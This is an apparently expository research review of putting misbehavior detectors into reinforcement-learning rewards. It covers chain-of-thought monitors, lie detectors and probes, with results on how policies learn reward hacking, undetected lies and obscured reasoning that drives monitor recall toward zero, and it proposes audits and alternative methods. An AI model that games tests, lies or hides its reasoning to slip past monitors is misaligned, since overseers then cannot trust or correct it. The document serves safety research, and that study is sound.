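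The detector was GPT-4o, which read the model's reasoning but not its actions. In a baseline run without the detector in the reward, cheating increased steadily. The detector didn't change during the run, but its recall rose to almost 100% by the middle of training because the policy stated its plans more and more openly.

In a second run, the detector acted as a veto. This policy wrote more honest solutions than the baseline throughout training and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate. Its reasoning now looked harmless even when it cheated, and the detector's recall fell to nearly zero.

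The second policy still cheated less than the baseline, even though a veto no longer deters hacking once recall is zero. This may be because the veto worked early in training and gave the policy more practice solving problems honestly, which raised p and reduced the benefit of cheating.

Baker and colleagues also used the detector to filter each policy's output, sampling up to 32 attempts at a problem until the detector accepted one. Early in training, the policy trained with the veto did better than the baseline on this test too, producing more honest solutions without getting more cheats past the detector. About a quarter of the way through training, the number of cheats it got past the detector began to rise quickly. The baseline's number stayed low because its reasoning still revealed its cheating.

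By the middle of training, the filtering baseline often failed to produce any acceptable attempt within the limit of 32. Suppose, for example, that 99% of attempts at a problem are cheats, and that the detector catches 99% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts. It then accepts only 1.9% of attempts, and the chance that it rejects all 32 is 53%. About half of the attempts it accepts are still cheats. Filtering avoids teaching the policy to evade the detector, but it works poorly when the policy almost always cheats.

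Baker and colleagues note that such simple hacks could escape detection in this experiment only because the detector did not see the actions. They expect complex hacks to be harder to carry out without revealing them in the reasoning, at least for current models.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* when they added a detector's score to the reward. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with a judge of the same size that read the prompt and the reasoning. On simple Python problems, hacking fell for about 400 of 1,500 steps, then returned as the judge's accuracy dropped.

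On two other tasks, difficult mathematics and translating theorems into formal language, the judge's accuracy fell sharply even when the reward didn't include the judge. Including it made accuracy fall further, although hacking still grew more slowly than without it. A drop in a detector's accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the policy has adapted to the detector, because ordinary training on a flawed task reward can also weaken the link between a model's reasoning and its answers.

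Anwar and colleagues countered this with a reward for reasoning that predicts the output. For each rollout, they estimate

I = log P(output given its own reasoning) − log(average P(output given each reasoning in the group))

I is high if the output is likely after its own reasoning but unlikely after the reasoning of other rollouts. With this term added, the judge's accuracy stayed high during training. The policy unlearned hacking on the Python problems and never started hacking in mathematics. On the theorem task, it hacked less but did not stop.

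### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave varied the accuracy of the detector directly. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts the facts. The detector was a small classifier on the activations of the original model, Llama-3.1-8B, so the policy could evade it only by changing its text.

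Simulated labelers chose between the two answers based on the values given earlier (2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie). They therefore preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, but usually preferred the truth to a detected lie.

The researchers then trained policies on these choices with two algorithms, GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO). For GRPO, they first trained a reward model to predict the choices, then used it to score new answers generated by the policy during training. DPO instead raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one in each existing pair, without a separate reward model or new answers from the policy.

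With GRPO, more than 85% of the policy's answers were deceptive when the detector's true positive rate was below about 70–75%. Policies trained with detectors whose true positive rate was above 90% were mostly honest. With DPO, deception stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates and rose only gradually as the detector became less accurate. The table shows three of the trained policies, each tested on 100 prompts.

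| Algorithm | Detector's true positive rate | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Almost all of the mostly deceptive policy's answers scored below the detector's cut-off, but many scored well above the truthful answers. A lower cut-off would still have caught many of these lies, but it would also have flagged more truthful answers. This fits the incentive that a hard cut-off creates.

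### Why policies lied above the break-even rate

If the true positive rate t had stayed fixed, these policies should have become honest once it exceeded one third, as noted earlier. By our arithmetic, which uses the expected-reward formula in Cundy and Gleave's appendix, the average reward of a lie is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

At t = 0.7, a random lie from the dataset earns −0.1, 1.1 points less than the truth. GRPO still produced deceptive policies at about this rate. Another part of the appendix puts the change nearer 60% for the standard reward model, which is also far above one third.

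Using preferences instead of direct rewards doesn't explain the difference. From the labelers' choice formula, we calculate that a reward model that couldn't tell detected lies from undetected ones would rank the truth above lies once t exceeded about 0.38.

The likely explanation is that t did not stay fixed. At t = 0.7, 30% of the lies in the dataset escape detection. If a reward model learns what these lies have in common, the policy can specialize in them. The detector's true positive rate on the policy's own lies is then close to zero, and each lie earns nearly 2 points.

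The learned reward model passes on only part of this information. Among 60,000 lies, 18,000 escape when t is 0.7, but only 3,000 when t is 0.95, so a better detector leaves the reward model fewer examples of undetected lies to learn from. To measure this effect, Cundy and Gleave trained a second, more capable reward model directly on the assigned point values. It recognized about 55% of undetected lies at t = 0.7, 35% at t = 0.88 and almost none near t = 1. They doubt that this fully explains the result, because the policy's deception rate rose much more, from about 25% to 90%, as t fell from 0.88 to 0.7.

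With the more capable reward model, policies became honest only when the detector's true positive rate was above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the standard model. This suggests that the required rate could be even higher if the reward came directly from the detector, as it does in most coding experiments. Cundy and Gleave did not test this, so 75% is not a safe target for other set-ups.

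They also tried a variant without a careful labeler to correct false flags, so every flagged answer earned −1. Results were similar for true positive rates of 50–90%. In preliminary runs, however, deception increased again above 90%, where false flags were common. They suggest the false flags gave the reward model more information about the detector.

### The KL penalty and exploration

A KL penalty limits how much training can increase a behavior that is rare in the reference model. In the running example with a veto, a hack that the detector never flags earns 0.67 more than an honest attempt, so the earlier formula exp(g/β) gives the factors in the table below. The table assumes the reference model produces such a hack once in 10,000 rollouts.

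| β | Odds multiplied by | Undetected hacks in the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 790 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 630,000 | 98% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 turns an uncommon hack into the policy's normal behavior. Cundy and Gleave also found that β had a strong effect when the detector's true positive rate was about 70%. With β below 0.05, about 90% of the GRPO policy's answers were undetected lies, and the deception rate fell towards zero as β increased. β mattered much less at a true positive rate of about 90%. With DPO, it made no significant difference.

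These values of β do not carry over to other tasks, because the effect also depends on the scale of the rewards. The penalty limits an honest method of solving a problem just as much as a dishonest one if both are equally rare at first and bring the same gain in reward.

Training can reinforce an undetected hack only if the policy produces one. Each of Wong and colleagues' coding runs sampled 102,400 rollouts. A hack with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per rollout would occur about ten times in such a run, while one with a probability of 1 in a million would occur in only about 10% of runs. DPO removes this exploration because the policy learns only from existing answers. The policy can still learn from any undetected lies in those answers, which may be why deception rose gradually as the detector became less accurate.

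Chance can decide whether a policy learns to evade the detector. Zhou and Tao (*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Python problems with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). Because the main hack was available from the start, they used two detectors that estimated how early in its reasoning the policy had settled on its final answer. They trained the model three times with each detector, changing only the random seed.

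The median detector score was zero at the end of all six runs. Hacks made up 9–16% of attempts in three runs and 88–94% in the other three. Both outcomes occurred with each detector. The penalty applied only to rollouts that scored above their group's average, so a group with uniformly high scores would also have received no penalty.

A third detector, an activation probe, gave scores close to zero because the training code applied it at a different position in the text from the one where the researchers had validated it. The scores were this low from the first recorded step, so the policy had no need to evade the detector. More than 95% of attempts were hacks at the end of all three runs, although training would have looked successful from the scores alone.

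### Detectors that kept working

Policies do not always learn to evade the detector, even with a strong detector penalty and a weak KL penalty. Jiang and colleagues compared several detectors as proportional penalties, mostly with λ = 10. The policy did evade one that scored programs by the words they contained. By step 240, that detector's AUC on the policy's passing rollouts had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, and cheats made up 46% of passes. At that AUC, the detector usually rated a cheat as less suspicious than an honest solution, so the penalty had begun to favor cheating. A detector that read activations and was not used in this training run still flagged 96% of the cheats.

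Other detectors did not fail in this way. A simple model using 22 features of the finished files still had an AUC of 0.98 within 240 steps, and cheats made up only 1.2% of passes. With the activation-based detector as the penalty, cheats made up 4.7% of passes at a KL coefficient of β = 0.1 and 2.8% at β = 0.0001, so weakening the KL penalty did not lead to evasion.

Penalties that were too small to stop cheating early in training sometimes stopped it later. At λ = 1, cheats made up 30% of passes under the activation-based detector in the first 120 steps. In the six runs that the researchers continued, the rate was zero between steps 260 and 360. Under a probe that read the model's activations after the model was asked whether it had answered truthfully, the rate was 39% in the first period and 51% in the second.

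The longest of these runs lasted 360 steps, so they don't rule out evasion later in training. The detectors were also trained on cheats by the same model on the same kind of problem, and developers rarely have such data before a new hack appears. Wong and colleagues found that even a probe trained on hacks from the same environment lost accuracy in new runs.

### What the combining rule changes

The next table shows what a successful hack earns in the running example when the detector flags it and when it doesn't.

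| Rule | Reward if flagged | Reward if not flagged | Gain from avoiding the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, λ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Veto | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft gate, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Screening | no update | 1 | no direct comparison |
| Cap | 1 − λ | 1 | λ, which falls as flags become rarer |
| Shield, penalty of 0.17 per block | 0.18 | 1 | 0.82 |

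An unflagged hack earns at least 0.9 under every rule, while an honest attempt averages at most 0.35, so no rule can deter a hack that the detector never flags. The rules differ only in how strongly they pressure a hacking policy to avoid flags. This pressure grows with λ, which fits Wong and colleagues' finding that stronger signals led to more evasion.

Screening puts no direct pressure on flagged hacks, but it still reinforces the hacks that the detector misses. Ward and colleagues compared screening with penalties in six toy tasks, using a 135-million-parameter model. Hacking remained common with both methods, and almost all of it was of kinds that the detector could not catch. Wong and colleagues found that screening prevented changes in activations. Together, these results suggest that screening removes the incentive to change what the detector reads, but that training can still select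 for hacks the detector already misses.

A cap also relaxes as the detector fails. In the first table of this section, the flagged rate falls to 0.13 after two updates, even though hacks by then make up 22% of rollouts and are increasing. With a cap of 0.15, the penalty would be lowered at that point. A learned shield is subject to the same selection as the other rules. In Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner experiment, the agent eventually found a violation that the blocking classifier did not recognize.

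These comparisons rest mostly on algebra. Baker and colleagues tested a veto, while Jiang's, Anwar's and Zhou's groups added the detector's signal to the reward or subtracted it from the reward. None of these studies tested a veto, a gate, a cap and a shield with the same detector and then measured its recall, so it is unclear how much the choice of rule affects evasion in practice.

Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT, a method that uses the detector without letting it change the reward. GRAFT adds two sets of new parameters to the model. Unflagged rollouts update both sets, while flagged rollouts update only the second, which the developer removes after training. The developer also trains the first set alone on separate problems that offer no hacks. Because flagged hacks keep their reward during training, the policy gains nothing by replacing them with undetected ones.

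On Countdown-Code, detectable hacks rose to as much as 38% of attempts during training, but undetectable ones did not spread. After the researchers removed the second set of parameters, hacking fell to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training.

But GRAFT often did worse than a reward penalty at the intended task. It can also fail if the policy starts producing only hacks during training, because then there are no honest solutions to reinforce. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which penalties lead to undetected hacking, so their results don't show how often that happens in ordinary training.

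## Watching the run and deciding whether the detector belongs in the reward

The reward rises and the flagged rate falls whether the policy learns to evade the detector or becomes honest. To tell which happened, the developer needs evidence that doesn't influence the reward.

### Checks to make during training

A hand audit of rollouts that the detector did not flag should come first, since these include the hacks that training is reinforcing. The sample should be random, because rollouts picked for looking odd don't represent the rest. A hack has to pass the tests to earn the task reward, so reviewers can save time by reading only unflagged passes. If they read n of these and find no hacks, the true rate of hacks among unflagged passes is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Finding none in 300 passes puts the rate below about 1%, while 30 would only put it below about 10%.

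The next step is to run a second detector that scores every rollout but never affects the reward. It should read different evidence from the first, not just use a different model, because in Wong and colleagues' experiments, judges that weren't used in training still lost most of the accuracy that the training judge lost. If the first detector is a judge that reads the finished code, the second could be a probe or a judge that reads the policy's reasoning.

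Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a separate score to find when hacking starts. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a quality score from one judge, plus 0.5 whenever another judge found a chosen irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The average gap between the full reward and the quality score measures how often the policy exploits the bonus, so a gap of 0.25 means that half of its responses have the feature. Hacking emerged in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. In four of those six, an audit at step 100 would have come too early, so one clean audit is not enough. In practice, developers don't know the judge's bias in advance and a second detector makes errors, so the start of hacking will be harder to see.

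The third check is to plot the flagged rate beside the audited rate, as in the example below. If only the flagged rate falls, the detector is failing.

Finally, it helps to measure task success on held-out problems whose tests the policy can't touch, and to count how often the same openings, words or code patterns appear across unrelated prompts. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a 35-billion-parameter model was trained to write stories with a learned preference model as its only reward. By the end, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A simple word count would have caught this, as well as a change in a counseling task, where the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

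### When flags fall but misbehavior doesn't

Suppose the detector flags 20% of rollouts early in a run and 2% later. At each point, reviewers read 100 flagged rollouts and 400 unflagged ones from a window of 10,000.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rollouts | 2,000 | 200 |
| Hacks among 100 flagged rollouts | 80 | 60 |
| Hacks among 400 unflagged rollouts | 20 | 77 |
| Estimated hacks in the window | 2,000 (20%) | 2,007 (20%) |
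| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The policy hacks as often as before, but the detector now misses 94% of the hacks. Sampling error can't explain this, since the 95% confidence interval for the later hack rate is about 16% to 24%.

The 2% flag rate was suspicious even before the audit. With its original error rates, the detector would flag 5% of rollouts from a completely honest policy. The lower rate means that the false positive rate has changed too, so the earlier measurements of the detector no longer apply.

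Raising the penalty would be a mistake. The break-even λ is now 0.65/0.05, or about 13, and a penalty that large would make avoiding a flag worth 13 times as much as solving the task. Instead, the developer should:

1. Pause the updates and keep all checkpoints and rollouts.
2. Rule out a bug by rescoring old rollouts with known labels. If the detector now misses those hacks too, the scoring code or the judge has changed, and the policy may not have adapted at all.
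3. Audit rollouts from the checkpoints in between to find the last one at which the detector still worked.
4. Sort the missed hacks. Some may exploit a new loophole, while others may be the old hack with different evidence. If many score just below the cut-off, lowering it will recover some of them.
5. Close the loopholes and retrain or replace the detector, keeping some of the newly labeled hacks aside to test it.
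6. Restart from the last good checkpoint. The current policy has already learned to avoid one detector, and training it against another could teach it to avoid both.

### Retraining the detector

Merkelbach and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Adversarial Training Makes Scheming Monitors Harder to Evade*, trained an attacker model to rewrite transcripts of scheming agents so that a detector would not flag them, then trained the detector on the rewrites it had missed. The detector became much harder to fool, even for models that were not used in its training. But those models were only prompted to evade it, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning keeps adapting for as long as the detector affects its reward.

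Baldo and colleagues ran a test closer to that situation, though they retrained the reward model, not a misbehavior detector. Working from a list of faults that the reward model encouraged, they used rollouts showing these faults to build about 15,000 new preference pairs and added them to the original 30,000. A policy trained on the new reward model still hacked it, mostly through different faults. Test set accuracy was 78.6% for the new reward model and 78.5% for the old one, so it did not reveal either model's weaknesses.

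### Penalties that change during the run

The main method in the same study, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and adds penalties as faults appear. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts, two from each of 16 groups, with their scores and a label showing which had positive advantages. It looks for faults that training is reinforcing and may propose one new penalty, with examples from at least two groups. A second pass discards proposals that duplicate an existing penalty. A smaller judge then checks every rollout against the whole list, and the reward becomes

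r = preference score − 0.5 · (number of active penalties the rollout triggers)

The system retires a penalty when no sampled rollout triggers it. Proposals run in the background, so they don't slow training.

The researchers trained for 200 steps of 512 rollouts on each task and measured quality with outside benchmarks.

| Training | Counseling, best checkpoint | Counseling, steps 150–200 | Writing, best checkpoint | Writing, steps 150–200 |
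|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The preference scores were misleading because they were higher without penalties over the last 50 steps, at 1.00 against 0.92 in counseling and 12.19 against 10.93 in writing.

In counseling, the system found 20 faults. The most common ones persisted at low rates, so their penalties stayed active, while several rarer ones disappeared within a few steps. Without penalties, more than 90% of final replies had at least one of the faults, and replies averaged more than four. With penalties, the average was below two.

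The judge that counted these faults was also used in training, so part of the drop could come from the trained model learning to evade the judge. The benchmark gains are better evidence, although the model that proposed penalties also graded the counseling benchmark. When a different model graded it, the score rose by about the same amount, from 3.59 to 4.05.

The method is less certain to work against cheating. A hack may be rare and hidden, unlike a reply that starts with "Okay", which is harmless by itself and easy to see. The method also can't act until a fault has appeared in several rollouts. The rule for retiring penalties is risky for serious misbehavior. Even if the rule uses all 512 rollouts in a step, a hack that occurs once in 1,000 rollouts will be absent from about 60% of steps. A penalty could also go unused because the judge no longer detects the fault. It is safer to keep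 each penalty for cheating until an audit confirms that the behavior has stopped.

### Repairing the environment and stopping early

Closing a loophole is better than penalizing its use, because once the loophole is closed, the policy gains nothing by disguising the hack. But if the developer fixes only the loopholes that the detector reveals, the remaining hacks will all be ones the detector misses. This selects for undetected hacks, though more weakly than putting the detector in the reward does.

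Discarding flagged runs has the same effect. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 50 end honestly, 40 end in a kind of hacking that the detector flags 90% of the time, and 10 end in a kind that it flags 10% of the time. Discarding every flagged run leaves 50 honest runs, 4 of the first kind of hacking and 9 of the second. The share of honest runs rises from 50% to 79%, but the hard-to-detect kind now makes up 69% of the hacking runs, up from 20%.

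The pressure is weak because the developer makes only a few such decisions, while reinforcement learning adjusts the policy after every batch. It grows if the developer restarts many times and keeps whichever run looks best. Random audits reduce the problem by finding loopholes the detector misses.

Stopping early can recover much of the loss when hacking develops gradually. In Baldo's counseling task, the run without penalties averaged 3.39 late in training, but its best checkpoint scored 3.69. Training with penalties reached 3.84, so stopping at that checkpoint would have recovered two-thirds of the difference. Finding the best checkpoint requires a measure that isn't part of the reward. Choosing the checkpoint by its score on that measure makes the score slightly too high, so the final evaluation needs fresh problems.

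Developers can also decide in advance what evidence they need to continue a run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, a run stops by default if its audits are overdue.

### Should developers train on detectors at all?

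Some researchers would keep certain detectors out of the reward, especially those that read written reasoning. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on how it reached that output or on the tools used to inspect the process, because training on tools that reveal misbehavior teaches the model to defeat them. Baker and colleagues found that their veto led a policy to hide its plans, and they advised against strong optimization pressure on the reasoning of frontier models. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects even to training on detectors of bad outputs, because this also rewards bad behavior that looks good.

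The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda defends work on the opposite approach in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that all training optimizes some imperfect proxy for good behavior, so there is no reason in principle to allow this for outputs and forbid it for internals. Activations might also show things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Nanda says he doesn't know whether training on internals would be beneficial and that researchers should find out, but he doesn't claim that frontier developers should do it now.

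*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favors training on some strong and varied detectors while keeping others for evaluation only. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) Two results suggest when training on a detector can work. Cundy and Gleave's policies became mostly honest when the detector caught nearly all lies, and the detectors that held up for Jiang and colleagues had been trained on the same model's cheats. Neither condition is easy to meet for a hack that nobody has seen yet.

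Much of the disagreement depends on how often a run goes wrong and how often the developer fails to notice. Suppose that without a detector in the reward, 20% of runs end in widespread hacking, and a held-out detector catches 95% of these. Then 1% of all runs hack unnoticed, and the developer has to deal with the 19% that the detector flags. Now suppose putting the detector in the reward cuts hacking to 5% of runs, but the detector catches only 30% of those. Hacking falls by three-quarters, but unnoticed hacking rises to 3.5% of runs. At that detection rate, training on the detector would reduce unnoticed hacking only if it cut total hacking below about 1.4% of runs.

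These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a second detector is so useful. If one of a different kind, kept out of the reward, still flagged 80% of the hacking runs, at most 1% of all runs would hack undetected, and far fewer would need to be repaired or discarded. Training on detectors looks better if alarms are too common to act on, and worse if a single undetected failure could be very harmful.

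### What developers have reported

Several developers train on verdicts about behavior, as Reflection and Xiaomi do with their vetoes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also attributes part of the model's improved alignment to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI tries to keep the model's written reasoning from affecting the grades.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines an incident in which OpenAI accidentally let graders see the reasoning of models in training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories. OpenAI discovered this after building a system to scan its training runs for such mistakes. The review adds that Anthropic made a similar mistake, exposing reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

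OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small, and Redwood mostly agreed. Seeing the reasoning had no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and a standard measure of how much the reasoning reveals stayed fairly constant. But neither test would detect a rare effect. A model that mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the graded trajectories, and got a lower reward only there, could learn to stop mentioning them without changing either result. That is only about 15 in every million trajectories, but frontier runs may be so large that it is still more training than most experiments on the subject have used. The reviewer put the chance that the incident had suppressed such evidence at about 3%.

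Keeping detectors out of the reward may not be enough to keep them effective. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. This control increased during reinforcement learning, even though OpenAI was "fairly confident" that training had included no significant direct grading of the reasoning. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a detector was reading its reasoning could make it write much less, which occasionally let it escape detection.

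OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this control. Better pretraining and some architecture changes help models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

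One possible cause is spillover from training on outputs. In Baldo's story-writing task, the reward model never scored the reasoning, but the share of reasoning texts that named the prompts' source, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%. These findings mean that a held-out detector needs regular audits too, but they don't make it safe to grade reasoning directly.

OpenAI also uses detectors as alarms. Its monitoring covers all tool use by Astra, including in training runs, and alerts staff who can stop the work. According to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes run first, then a model reviews the activity, an agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows before people respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red teams try to get around it. An alarm can stop a run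 without rewarding the policy for avoiding detection, although stopping flagged runs still selects, more weakly, for runs that don't set it off.

### Training without a detector in the reward

One alternative is to reward reasoning for being informative about the model's output, which Anwar's group did alongside a detector's score. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) instead describes a separate stage after the main training that uses no detector or labels. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less revealing, including one trained against a detector. The extra stage makes the evidence easier to read but doesn't penalize hacking, so the developer still has to act on what the reasoning shows.

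Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, changes which actions get credit. Suppose an agent weakens a test on turn 3 and passes it on turn 9. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces both actions because they led to the reward. Under MONA, the update for turn 3 ignores the later pass and uses only the immediate result and an overseer's judgment of whether the action is a good step towards the goal. The agent therefore has no incentive to set up a hack that the overseer wouldn't approve of, but it also can't learn useful strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognize. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that are rewarded within a single turn, as in the running example, and a policy may still learn to win approval for bad actions.

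Inoculation prompting, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists among related methods, changes the instructions instead of the reward. During training, the prompt asks for or permits the unwanted behavior, for example by telling the model that it may special-case the tests. A hack then follows the instructions, so training is less likely to teach the model to cheat when nobody has asked it to. The developer removes the instruction after training. But a hack still earns more reward than an honest attempt during training, so the policy may practice hacking instead of learning to solve the problems. The developer also has to know which behavior to name in the prompt.
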